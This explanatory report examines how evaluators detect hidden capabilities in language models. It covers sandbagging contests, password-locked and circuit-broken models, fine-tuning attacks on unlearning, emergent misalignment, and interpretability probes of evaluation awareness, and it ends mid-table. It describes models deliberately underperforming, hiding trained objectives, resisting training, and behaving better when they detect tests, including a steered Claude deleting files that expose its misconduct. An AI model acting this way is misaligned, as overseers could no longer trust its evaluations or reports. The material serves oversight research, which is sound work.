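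Reinforcement learning, like repeated sampling through an API, depends on the model succeeding at least occasionally. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this weakness by training the model on examples of successful answers.

### Harder locks

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues later made hidden capabilities harder to recover by using circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activations on a chosen subject. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), the team tried prompts with worked examples, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning, and methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering, which alters activations while the model runs, failed on the circuit-broken models.

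Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran a contest to test sandbagging detection. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models.

The table shows the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, the team had to give sandbagging models at least 90% and honest ones no more than 50%, so it probably exaggerated its confidence.

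| Model | What the red team had done | Before training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate an 8-billion one on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained the same large model to underperform only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Left an honest model's ability intact but made it overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
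| Maple | Left an honest model's ability intact but made it switch languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Padded the honest 8-billion model to make it look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its worst mistake was concluding before training that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Cedar had learned to match a real weaker model's token probabilities, so its errors looked like a weak model's ordinary errors. The team also grew suspicious of Yew, a small model whose errors were normal for its size.

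Prompting also misled the team. Apparently irrelevant system prompts sometimes improved honest models as much as sandbagging ones, and Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations, correctly flagged Cedar, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them.

The researchers later tried adding random noise to the weights. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) had reported that noise could restore a locked model's performance. On tasks where AISI's models were sandbagging, the best noisy version scored on average 9% above the starting accuracy, compared with 4% on tasks where they weren't. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify sandbagging models reliably.

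Training on a single correct transcript from a stronger Claude model worked much better. It raised Cedar's scores above those the password produced, and the blue team changed its mind about Cedar. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises, so it trained Oak on other tasks instead. Oak didn't improve at hacking, and the team dropped its correct suspicion about Oak. The researchers found after the game that training on a single correct transcript would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points.

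The results from Oak cast doubt on whether training on harmless tasks will unlock dangerous skills. Greenblatt and colleagues found that the effect of training on one subject spread to others. The same happened with Cedar, a model that sandbagged broadly, but hardly at all with Oak. Training the models not to refuse did not work on either, although it had worked in some earlier studies. Evaluators should therefore train on examples of the task they are testing.

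Honest models also improved sometimes. Training on one transcript raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. Tic-tac-toe scores often rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves it had seen. Oak gained 35 points from training, while the password restored only 13, so the training must have done more than undo the sandbagging.

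These false alarms matter if the evaluator wants to know whether a model is deceiving people, but much less in a capability test, where the evaluator wants the model's best performance and can use the higher score whatever caused the gain. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task when measuring capability.

A customer testing GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI offers no fine-tuning, has less access than the blue team had in the first phase, because the team could at least examine activations. The games involved only one blue team and two serious sandbagging models, both based on the same Llama model, so they show that a sandbagging model can escape a determined black-box search but not how often that would happen.

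### Estimating what prompts might extract

Even if nobody can fine-tune a deployed model, fine-tuning a copy of it may help predict what users could eventually extract with prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on models trained to forget hazardous biology. They made 64 models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods and added one model that another team had published. They compared five attacks that changed only the input with six that altered the model's weights or activations.

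The most successful unlearning method tested was a form of circuit breaking. The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and unlearning reduced this to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best input attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best attack that modified the model itself raised it to 66%. An evaluator who could only prompt the model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

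The model probably still had most of the knowledge before fine-tuning. The training material included biology papers, so the model may have relearned some facts, but such brief training could hardly have taught it the whole subject.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 models when compared with a private input attack from AISI that only the AISI-affiliated members of the research team knew about. Fine-tuning therefore gives a good cautious estimate of how well input attacks can do, but not a guaranteed upper limit, because the private attack did better on five models.

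A cautious estimate can also be far too high. The circuit-broken model's 66% after alteration was 38 points above the highest result from the five input attacks. Results from milder alterations, such as fine-tuning on unrelated text, were closer to those of input attacks. In predictions based on four attacks, including alterations raised the correlation between the predicted and actual worst case from 0.77 to 0.83.

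The team repeated the experiment on nine existing models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but nine models were too few to show a clear correlation. All the models in both experiments came from one small Llama model, so the figures may not hold for a frontier system. The results still give developers a good reason to fine-tune a copy of a model, even if they plan to offer only an API.

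### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are public, so before releasing them a developer has to consider the skills an attacker could teach the model as well as those it already has. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The imagined attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

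OpenAI compared the results with its own o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could, for example, give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Training substantially improved the model's performance in biology. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing. On one set of free-response questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the expert baseline. The trained model still fell short of experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, and it scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3.

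Further training had little effect on cybersecurity performance. The original model hadn't refused any of the tests and had already been trained extensively as an agent, so it may have had little hidden capability left to reveal. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Repeated attempts looked more promising than further training. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of professional-level security puzzles if it had 367 tries at each.

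OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained model did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without greatly advancing them. Their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but some of its choices made gpt-oss look more dangerous. For example, it did not give rival open models comparable training, which understated their worst case. Other choices may have made gpt-oss look safer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their scaffolds simple, so a determined attacker might do better. The conclusion also depends on whether o3 was correctly rated below High. Outsiders can at least check the work on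 gpt-oss, because they can download the model and train it themselves.

### Whether an artificial lock is realistic

A model that chose to underperform might behave quite differently from the locked models in these experiments. Researchers install a password lock with a short burst of training, and more training may simply remove it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by building the lock into tiny models from the start of their training. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small. The models had 18 million parameters and performed a toy task, so the result is only modestly reassuring.

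The locked skills may also have been unusually easy to unlock, since the researchers had specifically trained most of the models to perform well before hiding the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that a naturally hidden skill could take many more examples to unlock. They also didn't simulate a developer who deliberately makes a model resist fine-tuning.

A model that deliberately hides its capability might adapt to the fine-tuning test. Taylor and colleagues warn that it could perform well on tasks it recognised as training and continue to underperform elsewhere. It could also avoid good answers during reinforcement learning, leaving nothing to reward. Jang and colleagues trained models to do this, and the models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, but supervised fine-tuning quickly restored their skills.

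The artificial sandbaggers may be harder to catch than real ones in one respect, because their underperformance is built in and involves no plan that could appear in a reasoning trace.

Supervised fine-tuning on the test task has fairly strong evidence behind it. It worked on every kind of lock described here, and it has the advantage that the evaluator chooses the answers the model learns from. To keep hiding a capability, a strategic model would have to learn from those answers and still fail on very similar questions. No model in these experiments did so, but none of them had developed a strategy of its own.

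Good demonstrations are hard to find for the most capable models. AISI could use transcripts from a stronger model, but there may be no stronger model than the one under test if it is at the frontier. Human experts would then have to write the solutions, which is slow for a task that takes days and may be impossible for open-ended research. Demonstrations in someone else's style can also disrupt the way a reasoning model works, and the evaluator might then mistake the damage for a lack of ability.

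## Commercial fine-tuning services and open-weight stand-ins

To fine-tune a model, an outsider can either use a hosted service, where a company trains a copy of its own model on the customer's data and charges for access to the result, or download an open-weight model and train that. Companies built the hosted services for businesses that want, for example, consistently formatted reports or better sorting of customer emails. These services meet few of the needs of an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities.

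### A hosted tuning job

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer prepares a file with one training example per line, each containing a prompt and the answer the model should give. The file needs at least 10 examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. The customer uploads the file, chooses a base model and a training method, and starts the job. Training takes minutes or hours. In OpenAI's sample record, a tiny job of 1,700 training tokens took about 15 minutes.

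Google Cloud offers three training methods, which need different data:

| Method | What the customer supplies | Typical amount | Difficulty for a test of hidden ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | prompts with correct answers | hundreds to thousands | someone has to produce the correct answers |
| Preference tuning | prompts with a better and a worse answer | hundreds to thousands of pairs | the better answer may still be poor |
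| Reinforcement fine-tuning | prompts and an automatic grader | dozens to a few hundred prompts | the model must succeed occasionally |

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the model's loss on the customer's answers, and preference tuning makes the better answer in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them between −1 and 1, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grader can be a simple text comparison, another Gemini model, a Python function or a web service that the customer runs. An evaluator could use a web service to check whether the model had found a string hidden on a test server.

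Google's reinforcement service trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. If W is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, a low-rank adapter of rank r replaces it with

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training then adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 and a rank of 4, that is about 65,000 numbers instead of 67 million. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* warns that larger adapters can learn more complex tasks but need more data. A small one may be enough to bring out a skill the model already has.

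After training, the company checks the new model. If it passes, the customer gets a name or address for sending it prompts and pays for each use. Costs can add up for a university group, particularly with reinforcement fine-tuning. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, its Azure cloud service pauses a job once training and grading have cost $5,000, and the customer decides whether to continue.

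### What the customer can't set or see

Customers choose from the company's training methods but can't write their own loss function. An evaluator might want one that rewards correct solutions and penalises changes to the model's answers on unrelated text, which would help show that training hadn't damaged the model. The evaluator also can't add noise to the weights or train on the model's activations.

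The other settings are limited too. For supervised jobs, OpenAI lets customers set the batch size, the number of passes through the data (epochs) and a learning rate multiplier. Google lets them set the number of epochs, the adapter size and a learning rate multiplier. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the multiplier scales a base rate the company chose. Customers can adjust the rate without knowing its actual value, so another group couldn't reproduce the same training on a different model.

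Google's supervised fine-tuning also leaves out thinking tokens during training, so an evaluator can show a reasoning model the right answer but not the reasoning that leads to it. For a long exploit or a difficult laboratory problem, the reasoning may be the more useful part of the demonstration. Reinforcement fine-tuning trains the reasoning, but only if the model sometimes succeeds at the task.

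OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each epoch but keeps only the last three, so an evaluator who runs a ten-epoch job can't go back and test the model as it was after the first epoch. This is a serious limitation when the evaluator wants to know whether a skill appeared almost immediately, which would suggest that the model already had it. The evaluator can instead run several jobs with different numbers of examples, at extra cost. OpenAI's minimum of 10 examples also prevents an evaluator from directly repeating the single-demonstration test that worked in AISI's sandbagging games, although the evaluator could presumably submit the same example ten times.

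Customers of commercial fine-tuning services never receive the weights, so they can't inspect the tuned model's internals, give a copy to another group or keep the model running after the company retires it.

### Screening removes the examples an evaluator needs

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, which is partly why companies screen training data. Microsoft fails a fine-tuning job on Azure if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and names the categories involved. OpenAI told one customer, who posted the rejection message in the forum discussion *Fine-tuning blocked*, that the file had "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The message didn't identify the examples or give the number that would have been acceptable.

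OpenAI then tests the trained model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and "illicit", which covers instructions for illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI withholds the model from the customer if it misses any of them. OpenAI tells the customer which categories the model failed, but its guide doesn't include the thresholds or the test prompts. No category is specific to biological weapons or cyberattacks, though a model trained to help with either could well fail under "illicit".

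These checks can be hard to predict. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* said that OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged nothing in the file and that GPT-3.5 had accepted the same data. A second customer reported much the same in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a third said that a dataset that had once passed the checks on the trained model now failed them with the same settings, and someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. These are customers' own accounts of data that nobody else in the discussions could inspect, so they don't show how often the checks go wrong. They do suggest that evaluators shouldn't assume a file accepted once will be accepted again a few months later.

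The checks obstruct evaluators of dangerous capabilities even when they work perfectly. To find out whether a model is hiding an ability to write exploits, an evaluator needs to train it on working exploits, which the data check is designed to reject. The evaluator could train it on harmless programming tasks instead, but in AISI's games this barely improved the performance of Oak, the model that underperformed only at hacking.

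The check after training adds another bias. A model is more likely to fail it if training has brought out a dangerous ability, so the models that reach the evaluator will tend to be those in which training failed. A rejection isn't good evidence of ability either, because a model can fail under "illicit" by giving confident instructions that would never work. The evaluator would need to read and test the answers to know whether they work, and the company has blocked access to them.

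Hosted tuning is still useful when the correct answers are harmless. For instance, an evaluator could use it to study whether a model underperforms at mathematics or AI research tasks, provided the service offers that model.

### The models on offer

It usually doesn't. The companies offer tuning mainly for older or smaller models.

| Service | Models that customers can tune | Date of the list |
|---|---|---|
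| OpenAI, supervised | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | June 2026 |
| Google Cloud, supervised | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash | November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock, supervised | Amazon's Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | July 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock, reinforcement | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B | undated |
| Amazon SageMaker, open-weight models added in March | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and nine smaller models | March 2026 |

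GPT-4.1's snapshot dates from April 2025, nearly 17 months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The recommended replacement is GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's less capable current models.

Among commercial tuning services, Google's comes closest to offering frontier models. No model in the ordinary Gemini API has supported tuning since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, which directed customers to the company's cloud platform, Vertex AI. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a Vertex AI customer complained that Google was about to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro, in June 2026, without offering tuning for any successor. The platform is now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, tuning became generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October and for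 Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. By then Google had released four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, but the notes announce no tuning for any of them. All the tunable Gemini 3 models belong to the Flash line, which Google sells for speed and low cost.

AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. An evaluator can learn very little about Claude Fable 5.2 from it. Most of Amazon's other options are open-weight models, which a researcher with enough hardware could download and train with fewer restrictions. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* adds two more open-weight models, one from OpenAI and one from Qwen.

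### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, on a timetable published by OpenAI:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | organisations that had never run a tuning job can't start one |
| 2 July 2026 | organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new jobs |
| 6 January 2027 | remaining customers can't start new jobs |
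| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down, along with their tuned versions |

OpenAI told customers that fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired their base models. It retired GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 eight days after the last date for new fine-tuning jobs. A group that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 5 January would have nine days to run all its tests, and couldn't return to the model if reviewers asked for another experiment.

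The first two stages also restricted researchers more than businesses. A company with a tuned model in its product uses it every day, so it easily meets the 60-day rule. An academic group may tune a model for one paper, spend three months writing it up, and find that it has lost access. A new doctoral student whose university had never used the service was shut out in May.

Customers in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* speculated that OpenAI wanted to save computing power. Low demand is another plausible reason, since better models need less fine-tuning to follow instructions. Researchers can't expect a company to keep a commercial service running just because it is useful for safety research.

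### Emergent misalignment

Hosted fine-tuning has produced at least one important safety finding. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help with a programming task, and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The team then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another language model to grade the answers.

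On eight questions the researchers selected, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, even though its fine-tuning data was entirely about code. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others offered dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the tuned model's rate was about 6%.

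In the control experiments, training on secure code had almost no such effect, and the same was true of training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flaws alone therefore don't explain the change. A natural interpretation is that the model learned to act like someone who would secretly give a user bad code, though the experiment doesn't prove this. The tuned models also still refused most harmful requests, unlike models that had simply lost their safeguards.

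A hosted service suited this study unusually well. The training data was ordinary-looking code that OpenAI's screening accepted, and the team was studying the model's inclinations, so it didn't need expert demonstrations of anything dangerous. But the team couldn't examine GPT-4o's activations to see what had changed. It also trained several open-weight models, of which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct behaved most like GPT-4o but gave misaligned answers much less often.

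By June 2026, OpenAI's guide no longer listed GPT-4o for supervised training. A customer who still has access can try the experiment on GPT-4.1 until 6 January 2027. After 14 January, the original tuned GPT-4o models will no longer be available through OpenAI's standard API, so researchers won't be able to check the 20% figure on the model that produced it. They can still read the published answers, reuse the training data and repeat the experiment on open-weight models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, which a university can easily train and inspect.

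### Tuning an open-weight model instead

A researcher who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware avoids nearly all of these restrictions. They can write the loss function, keep every checkpoint, train on the reasoning and repeat the work years later. No company screens the data, so the researcher is responsible for storing hazardous examples and the resulting model safely.

The main practical obstacle is memory. Training every weight of a 70-billion-parameter model with a common optimiser takes about 1.1 terabytes (16 bytes per parameter), plus memory for activations. Training only an adapter takes about 140 gigabytes to hold the fixed original weights at the usual precision, plus a comparatively small amount for the adapter. Many university clusters can provide this. Groups without the hardware can rent it or use a managed service. AWS announced in *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports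 serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) that customers can train gpt-oss-120b on examples, preferences or rewards without managing servers. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Gemma 4 models of up to 31 billion parameters.

Some evaluations of open-weight models measure a real hazard directly, rather than standing in for tests of a closed model, because anyone can download and train the same model. If a fine-tuned open-weight model gives competent help with a cyberattack, that matters whether or not GPT-6 Astra can do better.

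One weakness of using an open-weight model as a substitute for a closed frontier model is that open-weight models lag in capability. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, estimated the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates predate the models of 2026, and neither is specific to dangerous capabilities. The gap may differ in cybersecurity or biology, where a developer may have left material out of the training data or trained heavily on agent work.

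A lag of a few months can make a large difference. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every D months, a model L months behind can handle tasks only 2^(−L/D) times as long. With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lag halves the length and an eight-month lag cuts it to a quarter. On AISI's Zero Energy network, for example, testing an open-weight model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol would have given no warning of what GPT-6 Astra could do.

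### From one model to another

A success on a weaker stand-in therefore says more about the frontier model than a failure does. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a closed model has some dangerous skill. If it does, a tuned open model has a 40% chance of showing the skill too. If it doesn't, the open model has only a 2% chance, because it is generally weaker. By Bayes' rule, a success on the open model raises the evaluator's estimate for the closed one to

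(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 95%

A failure lowers it only to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 38%

These numbers are invented, but the imbalance will remain as long as the stand-in often lacks skills that the frontier model has. Even a stand-in's success doesn't prove that the frontier model could do the same task. Developers use different training data and methods, so a model that is weaker overall can be better at a particular task, especially if the evaluator has just trained it on that task.

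The stand-in's gain from fine-tuning also gives only a guess at how much a black-box test misses in another company's closed model. If an open model solves 20% of a set of tasks when prompted and 45% after fine-tuning, and a closed model solves 50% when prompted, adding the same 25 points would give the closed model 75%. But there is little reason to expect its gain to be similar. The gain depends on how much ability prompting had left unused, which varies with a model's earlier training. It can also differ widely between subjects in the same model. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, it found a large gain in biology and very little in cybersecurity.

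Tuning several open models from different developers would at least show how widely the gains vary. If all of them improve sharply after a few demonstrations, an evaluator has good reason to distrust a closed model's low black-box score and to ask its developer for a tuning test. Even if none improves, the closed model could still have capabilities that the score missed, because no outsider has trained it.

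Methods carry over between models better than scores do. Researchers can develop a test for hidden skills on open models, as they did with password-locked models, and publish a procedure that a developer, or an evaluator with deeper access, could run on the closed model. Similarly, emergent misalignment appeared in both GPT-4o and Qwen, but at very different rates. An academic who had tested only Qwen would have been right to warn that GPT-4o might behave the same way, but would have badly underestimated how often it did.

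## What inspecting a model's internals adds

A researcher who runs an open-weight model can also inspect and change the calculations behind its answers. This is useful when the same answer could have two explanations. For example, a model may decline to break a rule because it generally follows rules or because it has detected a test.

### Reading and changing the calculations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. Each layer computes a new list from the previous layer's activations, and the output layer turns the final list into scores for the next token. API queries reveal only the model's output, while activations can reveal information the model represented at earlier layers, including information that does not appear in the output.

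The simplest way to read a model's internals is the logit lens, which applies the output layer to activations from partway through the model, as if the calculation had stopped there. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) applied this method to models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The secret word often had a high probability in the middle and later layers.

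A linear probe tests for something the researcher has chosen in advance. It calculates

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, and the researcher fits w and b to labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements. A probe can reveal whether a model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use even when its answers don't. The researcher needs to know what to look for and have good examples of it.

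A sparse autoencoder requires less foresight. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it. In the model whose secret word was "smile", feature 9936 corresponded to that word and was active on many tokens of an answer that never used the word.

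Even a short answer activates many features, so the researcher has to decide which ones to read. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) rank features by average activation multiplied by log(1/d), where d is how often the feature is active in general. A feature that is active half the time gets a multiplier of 0.7, and one that is active one time in a thousand gets 6.9. This lowers the rank of features for punctuation and common grammar.

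Gradients measure how much a small change to each number in a model's computation would alter the result. Suppose an evaluator is looking for 20 tokens that will make a model comply with a harmful request, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are about two million ways to replace one of the 20. An evaluator who can only query the model has to try replacements one by one, but one who also has gradients can approximately rank all of them in a single calculation and then test the best few. Casper and colleagues argue that gradient-based attacks are more efficient and find unusual failures more reliably, so a model that withstands them has passed a harder test.

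Probes and autoencoders can show that a model holds some information, but not that the information affects what it does. For that, researchers intervene. Steering adds a direction v to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

A negative α suppresses whatever v represents. Researchers can also set individual values directly. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), raising three of the thousands of values in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B made the model produce "lie" instead of "truth".

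### Suppressing the signs of a test

Apollo found that GPT-5 acted covertly less often when its reasoning mentioned evaluations, but this correlation did not show whether recognising a test caused the difference. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to test causation directly in Claude, by suppressing its internal representations of being in a test and measuring its behaviour again.

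The team first trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were much more active in the final version. In one set of scenarios, the team measured the features only on the prompt, before the model wrote anything, so the activity there could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about testing.

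A second method used logits from two models. For each possible token, the team calculated

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

and sampled from the result. This exaggerates whatever has changed between the models. With α at 1, the amplified Sonnet 4.5 called scenarios tests more often than the real one, and often sooner. Sonnet 4.5 therefore leaned towards that conclusion in some cases where it would probably not have written it down.

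The team then suppressed fourteen directions, one at a time. Ten were autoencoder features. The team computed the other four from pairs of contrasting prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

| Test | Normal model mentions a test | Normal model misbehaves | Misbehaves with a direction suppressed |
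|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the team also tried ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. None produced misbehaviour in the 100 scenarios, which makes the result for the chosen features persuasive.

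In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete files that would expose its own misconduct. With a test-related internal direction suppressed, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal answer hadn't mentioned a test, so an evaluator who discarded every transcript mentioning one would still have counted this refusal as good behaviour.

The effect was modest. On the tempting scenarios, the 9% rate came from the most effective of fourteen directions. Most of the others gave rates between 0% and 5%, and a rate of 1% is a single transcript. With nothing suppressed, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios and in over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing explained only part of the new model's improvement, which seems right.

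The result is also uncertain because the chosen directions might have represented some of the model's ethical caution as well as its suspicion of tests. The model deleted the files without reasoning aloud, which is unusual for misbehaviour in such scenarios, and the steering may simply have damaged its reasoning. In an earlier version of the model, without steering, four of the features only weakly predicted which of 1,000 answers would be misaligned.

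An API customer could have learned that Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in the 100 scenarios and usually said that they looked like tests. To find out how much treating the scenarios as tests explained the good behavior, the customer could only have changed the prompt, perhaps by adding that the scenario was real, and the model might still have treated it as a test. But Anthropic was examining its own model, and no outsider can repeat the experiment without similar access.

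Anthropic repeated the study on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Suppressing evaluation awareness again led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to the system card's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. These were mainly in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. A later study of Claude Mythos Preview found the same pattern, with less effect on deception and power-seeking, according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did normally.

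The problem may still grow. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although this had little effect on its behaviour so far. If a model can tell the two apart that well and stops mentioning it, an outsider who sees only transcripts will have very little warning.

### Anthropic's auditing game

The researchers in the Sonnet 4.5 study knew what they were looking for. Finding a problem that nobody has described is harder. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this harder task in 2025 with an auditing game, in which teams investigated a model without knowing what its makers had trained into it.

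Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. They also trained it to conceal this objective when people tried to draw it out. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective.

This is good evidence that an audit can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. But four teams are too few to estimate how often audits succeed, because three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. They are also too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. The same people can't repeat the game, since they now know the answer.

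An auditor who can search the training data may find the hidden behaviour described there, without needing activations or interpretability tools. If a team has both the training data and the activations, its success is weak evidence of how useful either would be alone.

Searching the training data probably helps more in a game than with a real model. To give a model a hidden behaviour, researchers often train it on documents that describe that behaviour, so a good search can find an almost complete description of it. A real model might pick up a bad objective from millions of examples, none of which mentions it. A search could still turn up a suspicious pattern, but someone would have to recognise it.

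The game also produced methods that need neither the weights nor the data. One is user persona sampling, where the auditor has the model write the user's next message. A model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. Another is prefilling, where the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), prefilling recovered partial hints about the hidden objective.

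### When clever prompting does better

Cywiński and colleagues compared such methods with interpretability tools on three kinds of secret-keeping model. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and the third tailored its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess each secret from the evidence a tool provided.

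Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish the sentence, did best overall. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped consistently, but less.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one hidden behaviour each from a set of 14, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything an Anthropic researcher wrote. They trained some models on example conversations and others on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They then used either a milder or a stronger method to teach the models not to confess. This produced four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

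The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it named ten possible behaviours, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Whether a public API supports it |
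|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | yes |
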